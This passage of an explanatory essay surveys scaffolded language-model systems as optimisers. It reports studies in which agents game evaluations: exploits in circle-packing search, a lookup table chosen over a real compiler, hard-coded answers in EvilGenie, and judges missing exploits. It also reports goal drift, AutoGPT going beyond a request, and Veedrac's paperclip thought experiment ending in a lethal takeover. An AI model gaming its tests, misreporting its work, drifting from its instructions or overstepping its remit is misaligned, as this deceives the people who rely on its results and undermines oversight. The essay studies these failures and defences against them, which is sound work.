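An exploit could spread quickly under the settings that Ishibashi and colleagues used for the circle-packing puzzle. Each island held at most five programs, and the loop chose a parent from the top fifth of the island 70 per cent of the time and from the rest otherwise. The top fifth of five programs is one program, so an exploit with the highest score would be the parent of about 70 per cent of the island's next candidates. Islands normally protect variety, but after every 50 candidates the loop copied the best programs to neighbouring islands, so an exploit could reach all of them.

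Some archives slow the spread of exploits by keeping the best program in each category. An exploit then replaces only the program in its own category. It still has the highest score, though, so the loop will select it as a parent more often than programs that don't exploit the measure, and its descendants can spread into other categories.

Runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and no filter produced scores above ten billion on this puzzle, where the best valid total is about 2.636. A simple geometric check would have caught them. The circles cannot cover more area than the square, so the radii of 26 circles cannot add up to more than √(26/π), or about 2.88. Ishibashi and colleagues removed scores above 3 after these runs. A limit like this is very easy to check, but it would not catch an exploit with a believable score such as 2.7.

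Their more general remedy was a second agent that read each candidate and barred suspected exploits from becoming parents. It flagged 7.8 per cent of the candidates from GPT-5.2-Codex in one setting and 16.6 per cent in another, and none from the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini.

The filter did not produce better packings. With the stronger model, the best valid total was 2.63599 with or without the filter in one setting, and slightly lower with the filter in the other. With the weaker model, the filter lowered the best total from 2.636 to 2.627, probably because checking used tokens that could have generated more candidates. Each condition had only two runs, so small differences mean little. The filter is useful for stopping a false result from winning, but there is no evidence yet that it improves the search.

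### Programs that pass the tests and do not work

Long software projects depend on proxies because nobody has time to read all the code an agent writes. SpecBench measures how far test results can overstate the quality of that code. It has 30 tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. Hidden tests combine the same features, as real use would. For example, a database might pass separate visible tests for joining tables and for grouping rows but fail a hidden test that does both.

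The main measure is the percentage of visible tests passed minus the percentage of hidden tests passed. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, but this gap varied greatly and tended to be larger in longer projects. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in code length. But length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some short projects also had large gaps.

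The most extreme case came from a task to build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. One candidate was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, Codex produced a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Because the search compared only visible scores, it selected the table.

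Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent wrote pieces of code that each worked alone but did not fit together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and hidden scores reward hacking, which uses the term loosely, since some of the gap comes from ordinary unfinished work. Either way, someone relying on the visible score would overestimate how well the code works.

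Changing the search strategy did not solve the problem. Claude Code had gaps of about 43 to 48 points with all three strategies tested: a tree search, a single chain of revisions, and a chain that always kept the best version so far. Tree search gave Codex its best hidden score but gave OpenCode, an open-source agent, its largest gap. Additional steps did not reliably close the gap either, and the worst cases often got worse.

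Model capability mattered more. Stronger models had smaller gaps, although none reached zero. Ishibashi and colleagues found that the stronger of their two models produced more exploits, but the results are compatible because the studies measured different things. A stronger model is better at building a program whose parts work together, which reduces most of the SpecBench gap, but it may also be better at finding a flaw in scoring code. A small gap on SpecBench therefore doesn't show that a model is safe to use with a weak evaluator.

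Adding visible tests that combined features narrowed the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler. More tests can reveal a requirement that an agent has overlooked, but they don't help much if the agent lacks the ability to meet it.

Human supervision does not remove the problem either. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous supervision, using a large established test suite. The compiler passed 97.8 per cent of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3 per cent of its hidden ones. In nearly all the failures, it accepted an invalid program that it should have rejected. The established suite contained only valid programs, so nothing during development had tested whether the compiler rejected invalid ones.

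### Do hidden tests and second evaluators work?

Hidden tests exposed the lookup table immediately, and they could also have prevented the mistake. If the search had used them for its final choice, it would have picked the genuine compiler, which passed 43 per cent of them, over the table, which passed none. Hidden tests lose this value if the loop uses them at every step, because it then selects for passing them too. They are most useful when the loop uses their results rarely or only once.

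In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared hidden tests with language-model judges. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a folder where the agents could read and edit the tests, and held back up to ten tests per problem. The hidden tests did not always separate shortcuts from honest solutions. Three of Claude Code's solutions passed every test although they relied on shortcuts that would fail on other inputs, and a few honest solutions failed a hidden test because they were slow or missed an unusual case.

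The judges read each solution and decided whether it was a real attempt. The two best judges made no known errors on problems with clear rules, but the data contained only 12 confirmed cases of misconduct. People reviewed the flagged solutions and only spot-checked the rest, so an exploit that every method missed could have gone unnoticed.

Zhao and colleagues cite a harder test, TRACE, a 2026 collection of 517 agent runs that covers 54 kinds of exploit. GPT-5.2 detected only 63 per cent of the exploits. Judges are probably good at recognising stored answers in a short program and much worse at finding a subtle exploit in a long run. A loop that selects for the judge's approval would also favour outputs that exploit the judge's weaknesses.

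The easiest remedy in *EvilGenie* was to fix the tests. Nine of the problems had faulty tests, some of which accepted only one arbitrary answer when several were correct. Codex hard-coded answers on four of these nine, but on only one of the other 145. Claude Code did so on three of the nine and three of the 145. The agents often could not pass the faulty tests without cheating.

### Could exploits spread between agents?

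Agents in teams could also pick up exploits from one another, even without an evolutionary loop to choose parents. A language model tends to continue the pattern in its context, and a teammate's successful cheat is both an example to copy and evidence that the evaluator will accept that cheat. Testing each agent alone could miss this, just as testing single answers can miss in-context reward hacking.

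When agents share their messages, a cheat may spread even after the evaluator rejects it, because the other agents can still see how it works. In an evolutionary search, by contrast, a filter can remove the cheat from the set of parents, so later prompts need not contain it.

Ishibashi and colleagues' two flagging rates are weak evidence of such spread. The rate was 16.6 per cent in runs where agents could consult a database of earlier attempts and 7.8 per cent in runs without it, but two runs per setting are too few to establish a cause. The database was also meant to include only candidates that had passed the filter, so any copied exploits would have to be ones the filter had missed. Where shared records do keep rejected attempts, deleting them might prevent copying better than marking them as failures, but agents could then no longer learn from them which approaches to avoid.

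## Can the whole system pursue a goal that the model does not have?

Reward hacking happens because a loop selects for whatever its evaluator measures, even if neither the user nor the model aimed for that result. A well-known thought experiment goes further and describes a model with no goals inside a loop that nobody meant to build.

### A script for getting paperclips

Veedrac (2022), in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, imagines a text-prediction model with excellent intuition but no memory between calls. A single pass through the network can do only about as much as a person could in ten seconds of thought. The model's training never rewarded it for gathering resources, and it has no information about the date or who is using it.

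Its owner asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model replies with a short program that works roughly like this:

```
goal = "This is part of a script to get the most paperclips by tomorrow.
        You can call the model again with this command."
ideas = model(goal + "List ideas to try.")
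for each idea in ideas:
    code = model(goal + "Write code for this idea: " + idea)
    run(code)
```

The model can write this without a hidden plan. It only has to recognise that language models can write simple programs and that a helpful answer could use that ability.

The owner reads the script and does not run it, but Veedrac considers what might happen if it were run. The script might crash or place a lot of unwanted orders. Or one of the calls might write a version that coordinates the programs by tracking the remaining time and passing it on. Later calls add error handling, spread to other computers and store results in a database. Then one well-organised branch shuts down the rest. The system now pursues paperclips quickly and ruthlessly, and in the essay it eventually kills everyone. Veedrac describes the system as "evolving around the model", which has not itself changed.

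The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model has no lasting goal of its own.
2. A program that calls the model in a loop can be a good answer to an ordinary question.
3. Once it is running, the program selects for outcomes.
4. The whole system therefore optimises for something that the model never wanted.

### Testing the premises

The claim that the model has no lasting goal was plausible for the text predictors of 2022. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to finish tasks, and also train them to refuse some requests, so current models have dispositions of their own. But the argument only requires that the model has no lasting goal of getting paperclips. A locksmith with no wish to rob a house can explain how a burglar would get in. A model can likewise plan for a goal it would drop as soon as the prompt changed.

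Models now routinely write programs that call language models, and in the Meta-Harness experiments a coding agent did little else. It is less clear that a model would offer such a program to someone who just wants paperclips. Veedrac argues that training made the model good at answering in general, and that the script is a good answer. Whether it is a good answer depends on how we rank answers. The script may rank highest if we count the paperclips that arrive by tomorrow, but it ranks far lower if we ask which answer the owner would be glad to have followed, since the owner would have to pay for every order. Training on human approval favours answers that people would be glad to have followed, though imperfectly.

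The premise about selection is the weakest, because the script does not select anything. It runs each program once, whatever happened to the one before, and has no line that counts paperclips, compares ideas or drops the ones that fail. The script barely passes Flint's test for an optimiser, since nothing in it would replace a cancelled order.

In the essay, selection begins only when a later call adds coordination and one branch starts shutting down others. Even then, it might not favour paperclips, because a branch survives by shutting down its rivals first, and the branch that does this best may not get the most paperclips. The winning branch in the essay saves the other programs to check that it is preserving their intent, but a real system might not.

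A weaker form of the conclusion is still right. A scaffold that can correct the system's course may hold it to a target more firmly than the model would. For example, in *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to search code projects for 10 to 100 items that fitted a description, while a hidden verifier counted the distinct valid ones. The researchers varied the controller, the part of the scaffold that carries out and checks the model's actions.

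With a standard controller, GPT-5.4 completed 30.6 per cent of the 36 tasks in one agent implementation and 16.7 per cent in another. The agents often resubmitted items or stopped too early. Another controller recorded what the agent had submitted, moved it on to search pages it had not seen, and kept the run going until the count was complete. This raised success to 69.4 and 77.8 per cent. Preventing early stopping was not enough, because agents could still waste their remaining steps on duplicates.

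When the model reports that it has finished and the controller sends it back to work, the persistence comes from the scaffold. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a system can pursue a goal that its model would have abandoned. However, it cannot test how far a system would go without a set limit, because each task ended at a number that a person had chosen. In the paperclip example, a person also chose the goal, but nobody chose how far the system would pursue it.

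### Would anyone run it, and would it work?

Veedrac raises the objection that someone has to run the script. In the story, the owner's refusal is enough to prevent the disaster. This safeguard was stronger in 2022, because coding agents now routinely run the commands they write. Some ask for permission first, but this helps only if the person approving a command understands it.

Veedrac replies that refusing to run agents would not remove the danger. Even if the owner asks only for advice on building a paperclip factory, the model might help invent self-replicating machines that somebody could use to kill everyone. This risk may be serious, but it comes from dangerous knowledge and doesn't require a loop. It therefore supports the essay's broader claim that very effective answers are dangerous, but not the claim that a scaffold can acquire aims of its own.

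Another objection is that errors accumulate. The script printed in the essay contains an error. It stores each idea under the name SUGGESTION but then prompts the model for code to implement SUGESTION, which is empty, so it would lose its whole list of ideas. It would still keep its goal, because it pastes the same sentence about paperclips into every prompt.

Veedrac responds to the fragility problem by arguing that only one branch needs to survive. If the branches were independent, at least one of many would probably work, as with repeated sampling. But they are far from independent, because they share a model and tend to share its mistakes. A surviving branch may also have changed its goal. Suppose each program rewrites the goal in its own words for its successor, and 2 per cent of these rewrites change it in a way that matters. After 50 generations, only 36 per cent of the branches would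 still have the original goal. Copying the goal word for word avoids this problem, but a system that revises its own prompts may not do so.

### Where the goal can be

Bagiński treats the goal as a separate thing that uses the model as machinery. But in a working agent, several parts can each have something like a goal. Suppose a town council uses an agent to reduce its schools' heating bills.

| Part | What it holds | What a change would do |
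|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The instruction to reduce the schools' heating bills | Replacing "bills" with "emissions" gives every later call a different aim |
| Evaluator | A script that adds up the cost of all fuel | Counting only gas would favour electric heaters, even if they cost more |
| Memory | Notes such as "head teachers have agreed to 17 degrees" | A false note can mislead later calls until somebody corrects it |
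| Weights | Habits from training, such as reluctance to leave children cold | Retraining affects every call, in this scaffold and any other |

Editing only the prompt may leave the system's behaviour largely unchanged, because another part still directs it towards the old goal. Researchers have tested this by giving agents prompts that conflict with their memory or training.

### When memory competes with the prompt

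Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund. They prompted the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in, and each stock suited only one of these goals. In some runs, they then used emails and news articles to push the agent towards the opposite goal. In others, they prompted it to pursue the opposite goal for a while and then return to its own. The main drift score is the share of available money invested in stocks suited to the agent's own goal in an undisturbed run, minus the same share in the disturbed run. If these shares are 80 and 60 per cent, the score is 0.2.

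All four 2024 models drifted to some extent. Under pressure, and with a prompt that simply stated the profit goal, their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A more forceful prompt reduced these scores considerably. Agents drifted further after spending longer on the temporary goal, usually because they failed to sell the stocks they had bought for it. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never had a drift score above zero for its purchases in 240 runs that involved a change of goal.

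Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, nearly every model drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction explains little of the drift. In another version, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own past replies with random strings. Drift scores rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. But an agent that imitates random strings buys nothing, so its high score reflects a breakdown rather than a new goal. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive.

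Newer models resist direct pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except the older GPT-4o mini. They then let the newer models take over from a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. All the takeovers started from the same drifting run, so a different run might have given different results.

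Menon and colleagues also tested what models do when the prompt conflicts with their history. After a model had spent 15 steps maximising profits, the researchers rewrote its original prompt to ask for lower emissions, without announcing the change or removing the record of its earlier actions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits, although Sonnet usually switched when it reasoned at length first. When a model did not switch, the system's behaviour followed the goal in its history rather than the one in its prompt.

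This result supports the idea that a system can pursue a goal that is no longer in its instructions. The takeover results, however, count against the paperclip story, because they suggest that a long-running system may drift from its goal unless something keeps it on track. A separate component can do that. *Push Your Agent* used ordinary code, while *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) leaves the working models unchanged and trains another agent to steer them back when they drift.

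Some measured drift is not a change of goal. Menon and colleagues found that, in their longer switching tests, models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the old ones. They count this as drift, but it could equally be an incomplete attempt at the right goal. In the takeover test, GPT-5 mini kept to the goal consistently only when the prompt stated that the budget included stocks it already held. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators have no standard way to tell drift from acceptable adaptation, such as changing priorities when new intelligence arrives.

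An agent can also keep its goal and behave badly. In a hospital version of the test, the prompt told agents to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while the test pressured them to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models had low drift scores, which means they made sicker uninsured patients wait behind insured ones.

### When training competes with the prompt

Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, found that the model is less neutral about the goals it serves than the paperclip argument assumes. They gave coding agents 12 requests in a row, along with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. For example, one version told the agent to skip a security check because it slowed the program down, and the opposite version told it to run the check every time. The code contained comments with arguments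 against whichever instruction the agent had.

GPT-5 mini skipped the check as instructed at first, but by the ninth request it was violating the instruction every time. It was much less likely to drift when the instruction favoured security and the comments favoured speed. Across three such pairs of values, the agents generally gave up speed or convenience for security more readily than the reverse. There were exceptions, such as when comments about lost accuracy led Grok Code Fast 1 to send out personal data that its instructions told it to anonymise.

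The scaffold and the form of the instruction were the same in both directions, so training probably explains much of the difference. The comments may explain some of it, since a warning about large fines is more persuasive than a complaint about slow code. The instructions were also rather artificial, and many programmers would approve of an agent that refused to write passwords into its code.

A model's trained dispositions therefore affect its behaviour throughout a run, and their influence can grow. In a paperclip loop, a model with a strong aversion to fraud would have that aversion in every call. But an attacker could exploit the same tendency by leaving false security warnings in a project to make the agent disobey its legitimate user.

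### Do safe habits survive inside a scaffold?

A disposition can only respond to what the call contains, and the scaffold controls that. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) asked six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. The study collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112 after exclusions. The questions tested social bias, truthfulness, unnecessary or missing refusals, and sycophancy (a tendency to agree with the user's stated opinions).

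Asked directly, the models gave safe answers 75.9 per cent of the time. The rate was 75.1 per cent with a ReAct loop and 75.0 per cent with a scaffold in which a second call criticised the first answer. It fell to 68.6 per cent with the third scaffold, map-reduce, which splits a question into parts, has separate calls answer them, and combines the results.

The calls that answered the parts rarely received the multiple-choice options. In a sample, half of the original questions had options, but the options appeared in only 8 of the 423 prompts for these calls. Gringras then added the options to every prompt for a set of questions on bias and truthfulness. This recovered between 40 and 91 per cent of the loss for four models and none of it for Llama 4. Much of the apparent decline in safety may therefore come from missing information and from the test's scoring method.

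Averages also hid large differences between models. With map-reduce, the average share of answers that resisted sycophancy hardly changed across the five models tested on these questions, but Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 49.0 to 32.2 per cent, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0 to 29.8 per cent.

These results suggest that trained habits mostly carry over when a scaffold passes on the full question, but can change when it does not. Every call in the paperclip script includes the overall aim, so a cautious model could object at any point. If a scaffold asked the model only to fill in one order form per call, a model that would have refused the whole job might help.

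The study cannot show whether a scaffold gives a system a new goal. Its questions had short answers, its ReAct agents had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a tool for searching the prompt, and nothing they did had consequences outside the test. Gringras also did not test deception or dangerous abilities. The small average effects of two scaffolds are therefore weak evidence about agents that work for hours with access to email and money. Gringras cites a study by Yin and colleagues of 750 tasks for embodied agents, in which agent design affected safety more than the choice of model did.

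### Are goals in plain language safer?

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in 2023 that language agents make two old problems of AI safety easier. The first is writing down a goal correctly. In one experiment, researchers trained a system to race a boat in a video game and rewarded it for passing flags along the course. It learned to skip most of the race and circle past the flags repeatedly. A designer could instead ask a language agent to win the race. The second problem is that a system may learn a different goal in training from the one its designers intended. An agent that understands ordinary words should be better at applying a stated goal sensibly in a new situation. People can also read its instructions, plans and notes.

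This is a good argument about the prompt, since current models usually interpret everyday instructions sensibly. It is much weaker for a scaffold that also has an evaluator, because putting the goal in words does not help much if the system selects for a numerical score. The circle-packing searches began with a clear written task, and the loop still selected programs that exploited the scoring code.

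Words may also affect a model in ways that a human reader would not expect. Researchers found strings that made some GPT-3 models behave bizarrely, although later models do not react to the same strings. A speculative possibility is that harmful text in the training data gives a phrase unwanted associations. For example, a prompt full of references to Renaissance Italy might make an agent more Machiavellian. An informal search for such prompts in a simple scaffold found none that a casual reader would miss.

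Ordinary ambiguity in requests is a more practical problem. Dan Neidle, a British tax campaigner, reported that he asked AutoGPT to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes, and that it then tried to alert the tax authority. Some users might welcome this, but it went beyond the request.

Readable goals are useful for oversight only if they match what the agent does, and the evidence on this is mixed. When Arike and colleagues asked agents to state their goals at the end of a run, the models that drifted most were the most likely to state the wrong goal. Menon and colleagues found that several newer models correctly identified their new goal but failed to act on it fully, a problem that someone reading only the agents' statements would have missed.

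Keeping the goal in a separate file also makes it easier to change. A person can correct it in seconds, but an agent with permission to edit its own scaffold can alter it just as quickly. If the goal were spread through billions of weights, the agent would first have to work out which ones to alter. Designers can reduce the risk of an agent changing its own goal by storing the prompt and the evaluator where the agent cannot write to them. Marking them as off limits is not enough, as the OpenEvolve searches for cache rules showed.

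Selection can operate among scaffolds as well as inside them. Programmers copy and extend the projects that work best. If many programmers want agents that make as much money as possible, the most forceful designs may spread even though nobody set out to create a forceful agent.

### Does the danger come from training instead?

Some people who worry about AI think the danger comes from reinforcement learning. They argue that a language model trained only to predict text imitates many characters without sharing their goals, and that a small amount of further training does little to change this. Reinforcement learning rewards outcomes, so it can produce a model that pursues them. They conclude that developers should use little reinforcement learning and make the model useful in other ways, such as scaffolding.

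One alignment researcher who had publicly defended this view later retracted it. The researcher argued that a system that does research better than people can would meet obstacles nobody had foreseen, and would have to choose actions for their consequences to overcome them. By this argument, any system with that ability is goal-directed to some extent, however its developers produced it. Reinforcement learning is a common way to produce the ability, but using less of it does not make an equally capable system safer.

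Critics of the retraction distinguish between being able to pursue a goal and having one fixed goal in every situation. A capable model might work hard on whatever goal its context supplies and have no interest in it afterwards. The reply is that this state is unstable: a person who stopped caring about money every Tuesday would regret it on Wednesday and try to change, and a capable system might likewise remove its own inconsistencies. But this reply assumes that the system has some lasting preference by which to judge the lapse, which is the point in dispute.

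The retraction is compatible with Veedrac's argument, which requires the complete system to choose actions for their results, whichever part does the choosing. If a model has no lasting goals and takes its goals from its context, a scaffold that puts the same goal in every context can make the system behave as though it had a fixed goal for as long as the program runs. Removing lasting goals from the model would not prevent this, though stopping the program or changing the goal it supplies might.

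## Where do scaffolded models belong among strong optimisers?

A scaffolded model is hard to classify as a single kind of optimiser because its goal, memory and persistence may each come from a different part of the system. Several writers have classified optimisers, and each classification depends on a different feature of a model in a loop.

### The note that introduced the term

The web note *A taxanomy of strong optimzers; and "scaffolded optimizers"* lists three classes: optimisers in general, agentic optimisers and scaffolded optimisers. Its author defines agents as things that have reasons with "motivational force". For example, someone who takes an umbrella because it is raining is an agent, since the rain is a reason that moves them to act. The author says this conception is common in academic philosophy and expects people who work on AI alignment to find it unsatisfying.

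One view of AI risk gives the list a practical purpose. It holds that the danger comes from strong optimisers of any kind, because they tend to seek large effects on the world and people may not know how to direct them. The author offers this view as only one useful stance.

The author twice calls the taxonomy "fake", and its classes are not separate. The general class contains the other two, which overlap. For example, the doctor who buys bed nets to prevent malaria both acts for a reason and relies on markets.

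Whether a system is an agent and how much it depends on outside machinery are better treated as separate questions. Flint counts a tree as an optimising system because it keeps growing upwards after losing a branch, but not as a goal-directed agent. A population of viruses depends on cells and does not act for reasons, while a person who walks to a well acts for a reason and needs very little outside machinery.

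A coding agent clearly depends on outside machinery, but it is harder to say whether it acts for reasons. It may write "the test fails because the list is unsorted" and then sort the list. Someone could delete or change that sentence before the next model call and see whether the agent acts differently. If it does, the sentence influenced the action, though many philosophers would require more before calling it a reason.

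### Selection and control

Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, separates optimisers that can try many options from those that get only one attempt. A selection process builds an option, scores it, tries another, and outputs the best. Demski's example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that repeatedly alters a candidate solution and becomes less likely to accept a worse one as it runs. A control process follows a single path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses its sensors to adjust its course but can't fly the route again.

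This affects how we can count optimisation in bits. For a selection process, we can compare the output with an option chosen at random. For a missile, we have to assume where it would have gone otherwise, and no baseline is obviously right.

Many systems combine search and control. A chess program controls the course of a game, since it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible lines of play. A search that decides what to test next also contains a controller, because each test irreversibly uses up computing time.

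Best-of-n is selection. The same tool-using agent can be part of a selection process when a programmer can run it many times and keep the best result, and a controller when nobody can undo its actions. This fits a view that Demski considers near the end of the essay, that selection and control are two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

### Selective and predictive optimisers

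Douglas (2026), in *Optimisation: Selective versus Predictive*, distinguishes two ways a system can come to be good at achieving an outcome. Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic through selection, because the drug kills those that aren't resistant. A hacker uses prediction to work out what will get them into a secure system.

Douglas warns against mistaking selective processes for predictive ones. Selected behaviour often fails in new conditions, and it may achieve things nobody intended. An observer may also underestimate how much optimisation produced it, because the search is no longer visible.

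The two divisions use similar words but classify some systems differently. A program that plays Connect Four by tree search uses selection in Demski's sense, because it compares many lines of play. Douglas lists it as predictive, because it works out where each move would lead.

Evolutionary program search would fit best in the column Douglas labels "weird mix", alongside AlphaZero, a game-playing program that trains on its own games. The language model predicts which changes might help, and the loop keeps the ones that score well. Douglas's warnings therefore apply to what the search finds, including the cache rules that discarded nothing and the Meta-Harness scaffold whose advantage did not reliably carry over to other models.

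### Is gradient descent selective?

Douglas gives gradient descent as one example of selective optimisation. Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network, and it repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the error. One commenter objected that it has no pool of candidates and never rejects any. Another replied that "with a squint" it is the same as natural selection.

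A short calculation shows what the reply means. Let θ be the network's weights, *F*(θ) their score and *g* the slope of the score at θ. Add a small random change δ that is equally likely to point in any direction, with variance σ² for each weight. Keep the change with probability ½ + *k*(*F*(θ + δ) − *F*(θ)), where *k* is a small positive constant, so that better variants survive more often. For small changes, the difference in score is about *g*·δ, and the average step is

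average of δ(½ + *k* *g*·δ) = *k*σ²*g*.

The random changes cancel out except for the part that lines up with the slope, so on average mutation and selection move in the same direction as gradient descent would.

This requires a fixed measure of fitness and extremely small mutations, and real evolution has neither. It also holds only on average. In a network with a million weights, the part of a random change that lies along the slope is typically about a thousandth of the change's length. Nearly all of each step is therefore noise, whereas gradient descent calculates the direction of the slope.

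Random changes can still train large models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used an evolutionary method to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters. They describe the method as fundamentally different from the usual training. The commenter who raised the objection cited this work as a sign that the difference matters in practice.

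Both sides have a point, since the two methods move in the same direction on average but search differently. Another reply made the distinction less clear by arguing that selection is a special case of prediction that assumes the future will be like the past. The number of candidates a system considers and what scores them are better guides to how it will behave than whether it is selective.

### A search inside the network

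Training could also produce a network that does its own searching. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call such a network a mesa-optimiser and the training process that built it the base optimiser. A mesa-optimiser contains both the search and the objective that guides it. They compare this to evolution, which produced human brains that make plans, including plans not to have children.

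The network's objective may differ from the one used in training. Suppose training rewards a network for reaching doors in mazes, and all the doors are red. The network might learn to look for doors or for red things. Its behaviour would be the same in either case until a maze contained a blue door.

Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain when training would favour an internal search. Training has *P* bits of optimisation to spend and must prepare the network for *N* situations that each need a completely different policy. Building a search that supplies *x* bits in any situation costs *f*(*x*) bits of training. The rest goes into tuning and is shared among the situations, so each situation gets a total of

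(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*.

Suppose *P* is 10,000 and *f*(*x*) is *x*². The total is highest when *x* is *N*/2, up to the point where the internal search uses all of *P*. With 10 situations, the search supplies 5 of about 1,000 bits. With 100 situations it supplies 50 of 125, and with 200 it supplies all 100. The more varied the environment, the more useful it is to learn to search rather than learn the answers.

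A scaffold can supply search without any training. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that search written in code, such as the tree search in game-playing programs, might reduce the benefit of internal search. This does not follow from their formula alone, because adding a fixed number of bits from outside raises the total but leaves the best *x* unchanged. It requires a further assumption, such as that the two searches would find mostly the same improvements. They also say that the ability to store and recall information makes internal search easier to learn, so training a model inside a scaffold with memory could instead favour internal search.

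The main practical difference between scaffolded models and mesa-optimisers is that people can inspect a search written in code. They can read and change its objective, count the candidates and stop the program. A mesa-optimiser's objective is somewhere in its weights, where researchers may not be able to find it. But this advantage largely disappears if the scaffold's evaluator is another language model.

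A system can also have both kinds of search. Suppose a loop samples ten routes through a building from a network and keeps the shortest. If the network has learned to select routes that pass red doors, the loop returns the shortest of those, and a programmer who reads only the loop's code will not find that criterion.

The term "direct optimiser" applies whether the search happens inside the trained network or elsewhere, such as in a scaffold. "Mesa-optimiser" is narrower because it requires the search to be inside the trained network, although a reader of Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation" commented that a direct optimiser sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimiser.

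### Eight systems compared

The table shows which part of each system makes proposals, evaluates them, stores information and holds the goal.

| System | Proposals | Evaluation | Memory | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A switch with two positions | A comparison of the temperature with the dial | Almost none | The dial |
| Bare model | The weights | None during the call | The prompt and the text so far | The prompt and trained habits |
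| Best-of-n sampler | The weights, *n* times | An outside evaluator | A list of scored answers | The prompt for drafting, the evaluator for choosing |
| Tool-using agent | The weights | Test results and error messages, which the model interprets | The context and files | The prompt, the tests and trained habits |
| Evolutionary program search | The weights, starting from parent programs | The user's scoring code | The population | Mainly the scoring code |
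| Reasoning model | The weights, several times in one call | The weights again | The train of thought | The prompt and trained habits |
| Team of agents | Several models, or copies of one | Tests, or other agents | Shared files and messages | A common task, divided among prompts |
| Company | Employees and their software | Managers, accounts and customers | Records and people | Owners, managers and the need to make money |

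A reasoning model and a tool-using agent may go through the same cycle of trying and correcting. The reasoning model checks its work by rereading it, while the agent can also run tests. A failed test can reveal a mistake that the model would not have found by rereading.

The candidates in an evolutionary search can themselves be search programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) used AlphaEvolve to evolve such programs. The evaluator ran each one for a fixed time and scored the best construction it found.

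Teams of agents share some information and store some separately. *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes CORAL, a system in which several coding agents work in separate copies of a project and share their best solutions. After repeated failures, the scaffold prompts the agents to change strategy.

The company row is the hardest to fill in, because the same people appear in several columns and have goals of their own. The company is also subject to an outside optimiser, the market. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern describes large firms as planned economies that solve enormous logistics problems internally but don't control the market around them. Their planning is quick but can be badly wrong, and the market eventually removes firms whose plans fail, though slowly and wastefully. Evolutionary program search has a similar structure,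 in which a model suggests changes and an evaluator rejects most of them.

### Taking the parts away

A removal test measures how much a system depends on each of its parts. One run uses the model without the loop, another uses the loop without the model, and the test measures how much optimisation remains in each.

When the best-of-n sampler was used to repair the median function, one in four of the model's attempts passed the tests. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 99 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for a single attempt without the loop. The loop therefore almost quadruples the chance of success, which is worth about 2 bits. If random typing replaced the model, each attempt would have about one chance in 2³³⁴ of passing, by the earlier estimate, and 16 attempts would improve this only to one in 2³³⁰. By this measure, the model supplies almost all the optimisation.

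Random typing is an unfair replacement, because nobody would build a search around it. For evolutionary program search, researchers have tried more sensible ones.

Xu, Han and colleagues compared several loops on 40 programming contest problems that have no known exact solution, such as planning the route of a patrol car with a camera. Every search used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had 600,000 tokens per problem, which cost about four dollars.

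| Search | How it works | Programs tested per problem | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Writes separate programs and never revises them | 96 | 1,426 |
| ShinkaEvolve | Evolves programs from an archive | 27 | 1,402 |
| Independent refinement | Starts afresh several times and revises each program after testing | 54 | 1,560 |
| FlashEvolve | Revises in the same way, but mostly starts from the best program so far | 41 | 1,542 |

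Removing revision lowered the score by more than 130 points, but removing the archive did not lower it. ShinkaEvolve's prompts include earlier programs from the archive, so each new program uses more tokens, and its score also improved less per program tested. The researchers used their own adaptation of ShinkaEvolve, which scored 108 points below FlashEvolve even with twice the tokens.

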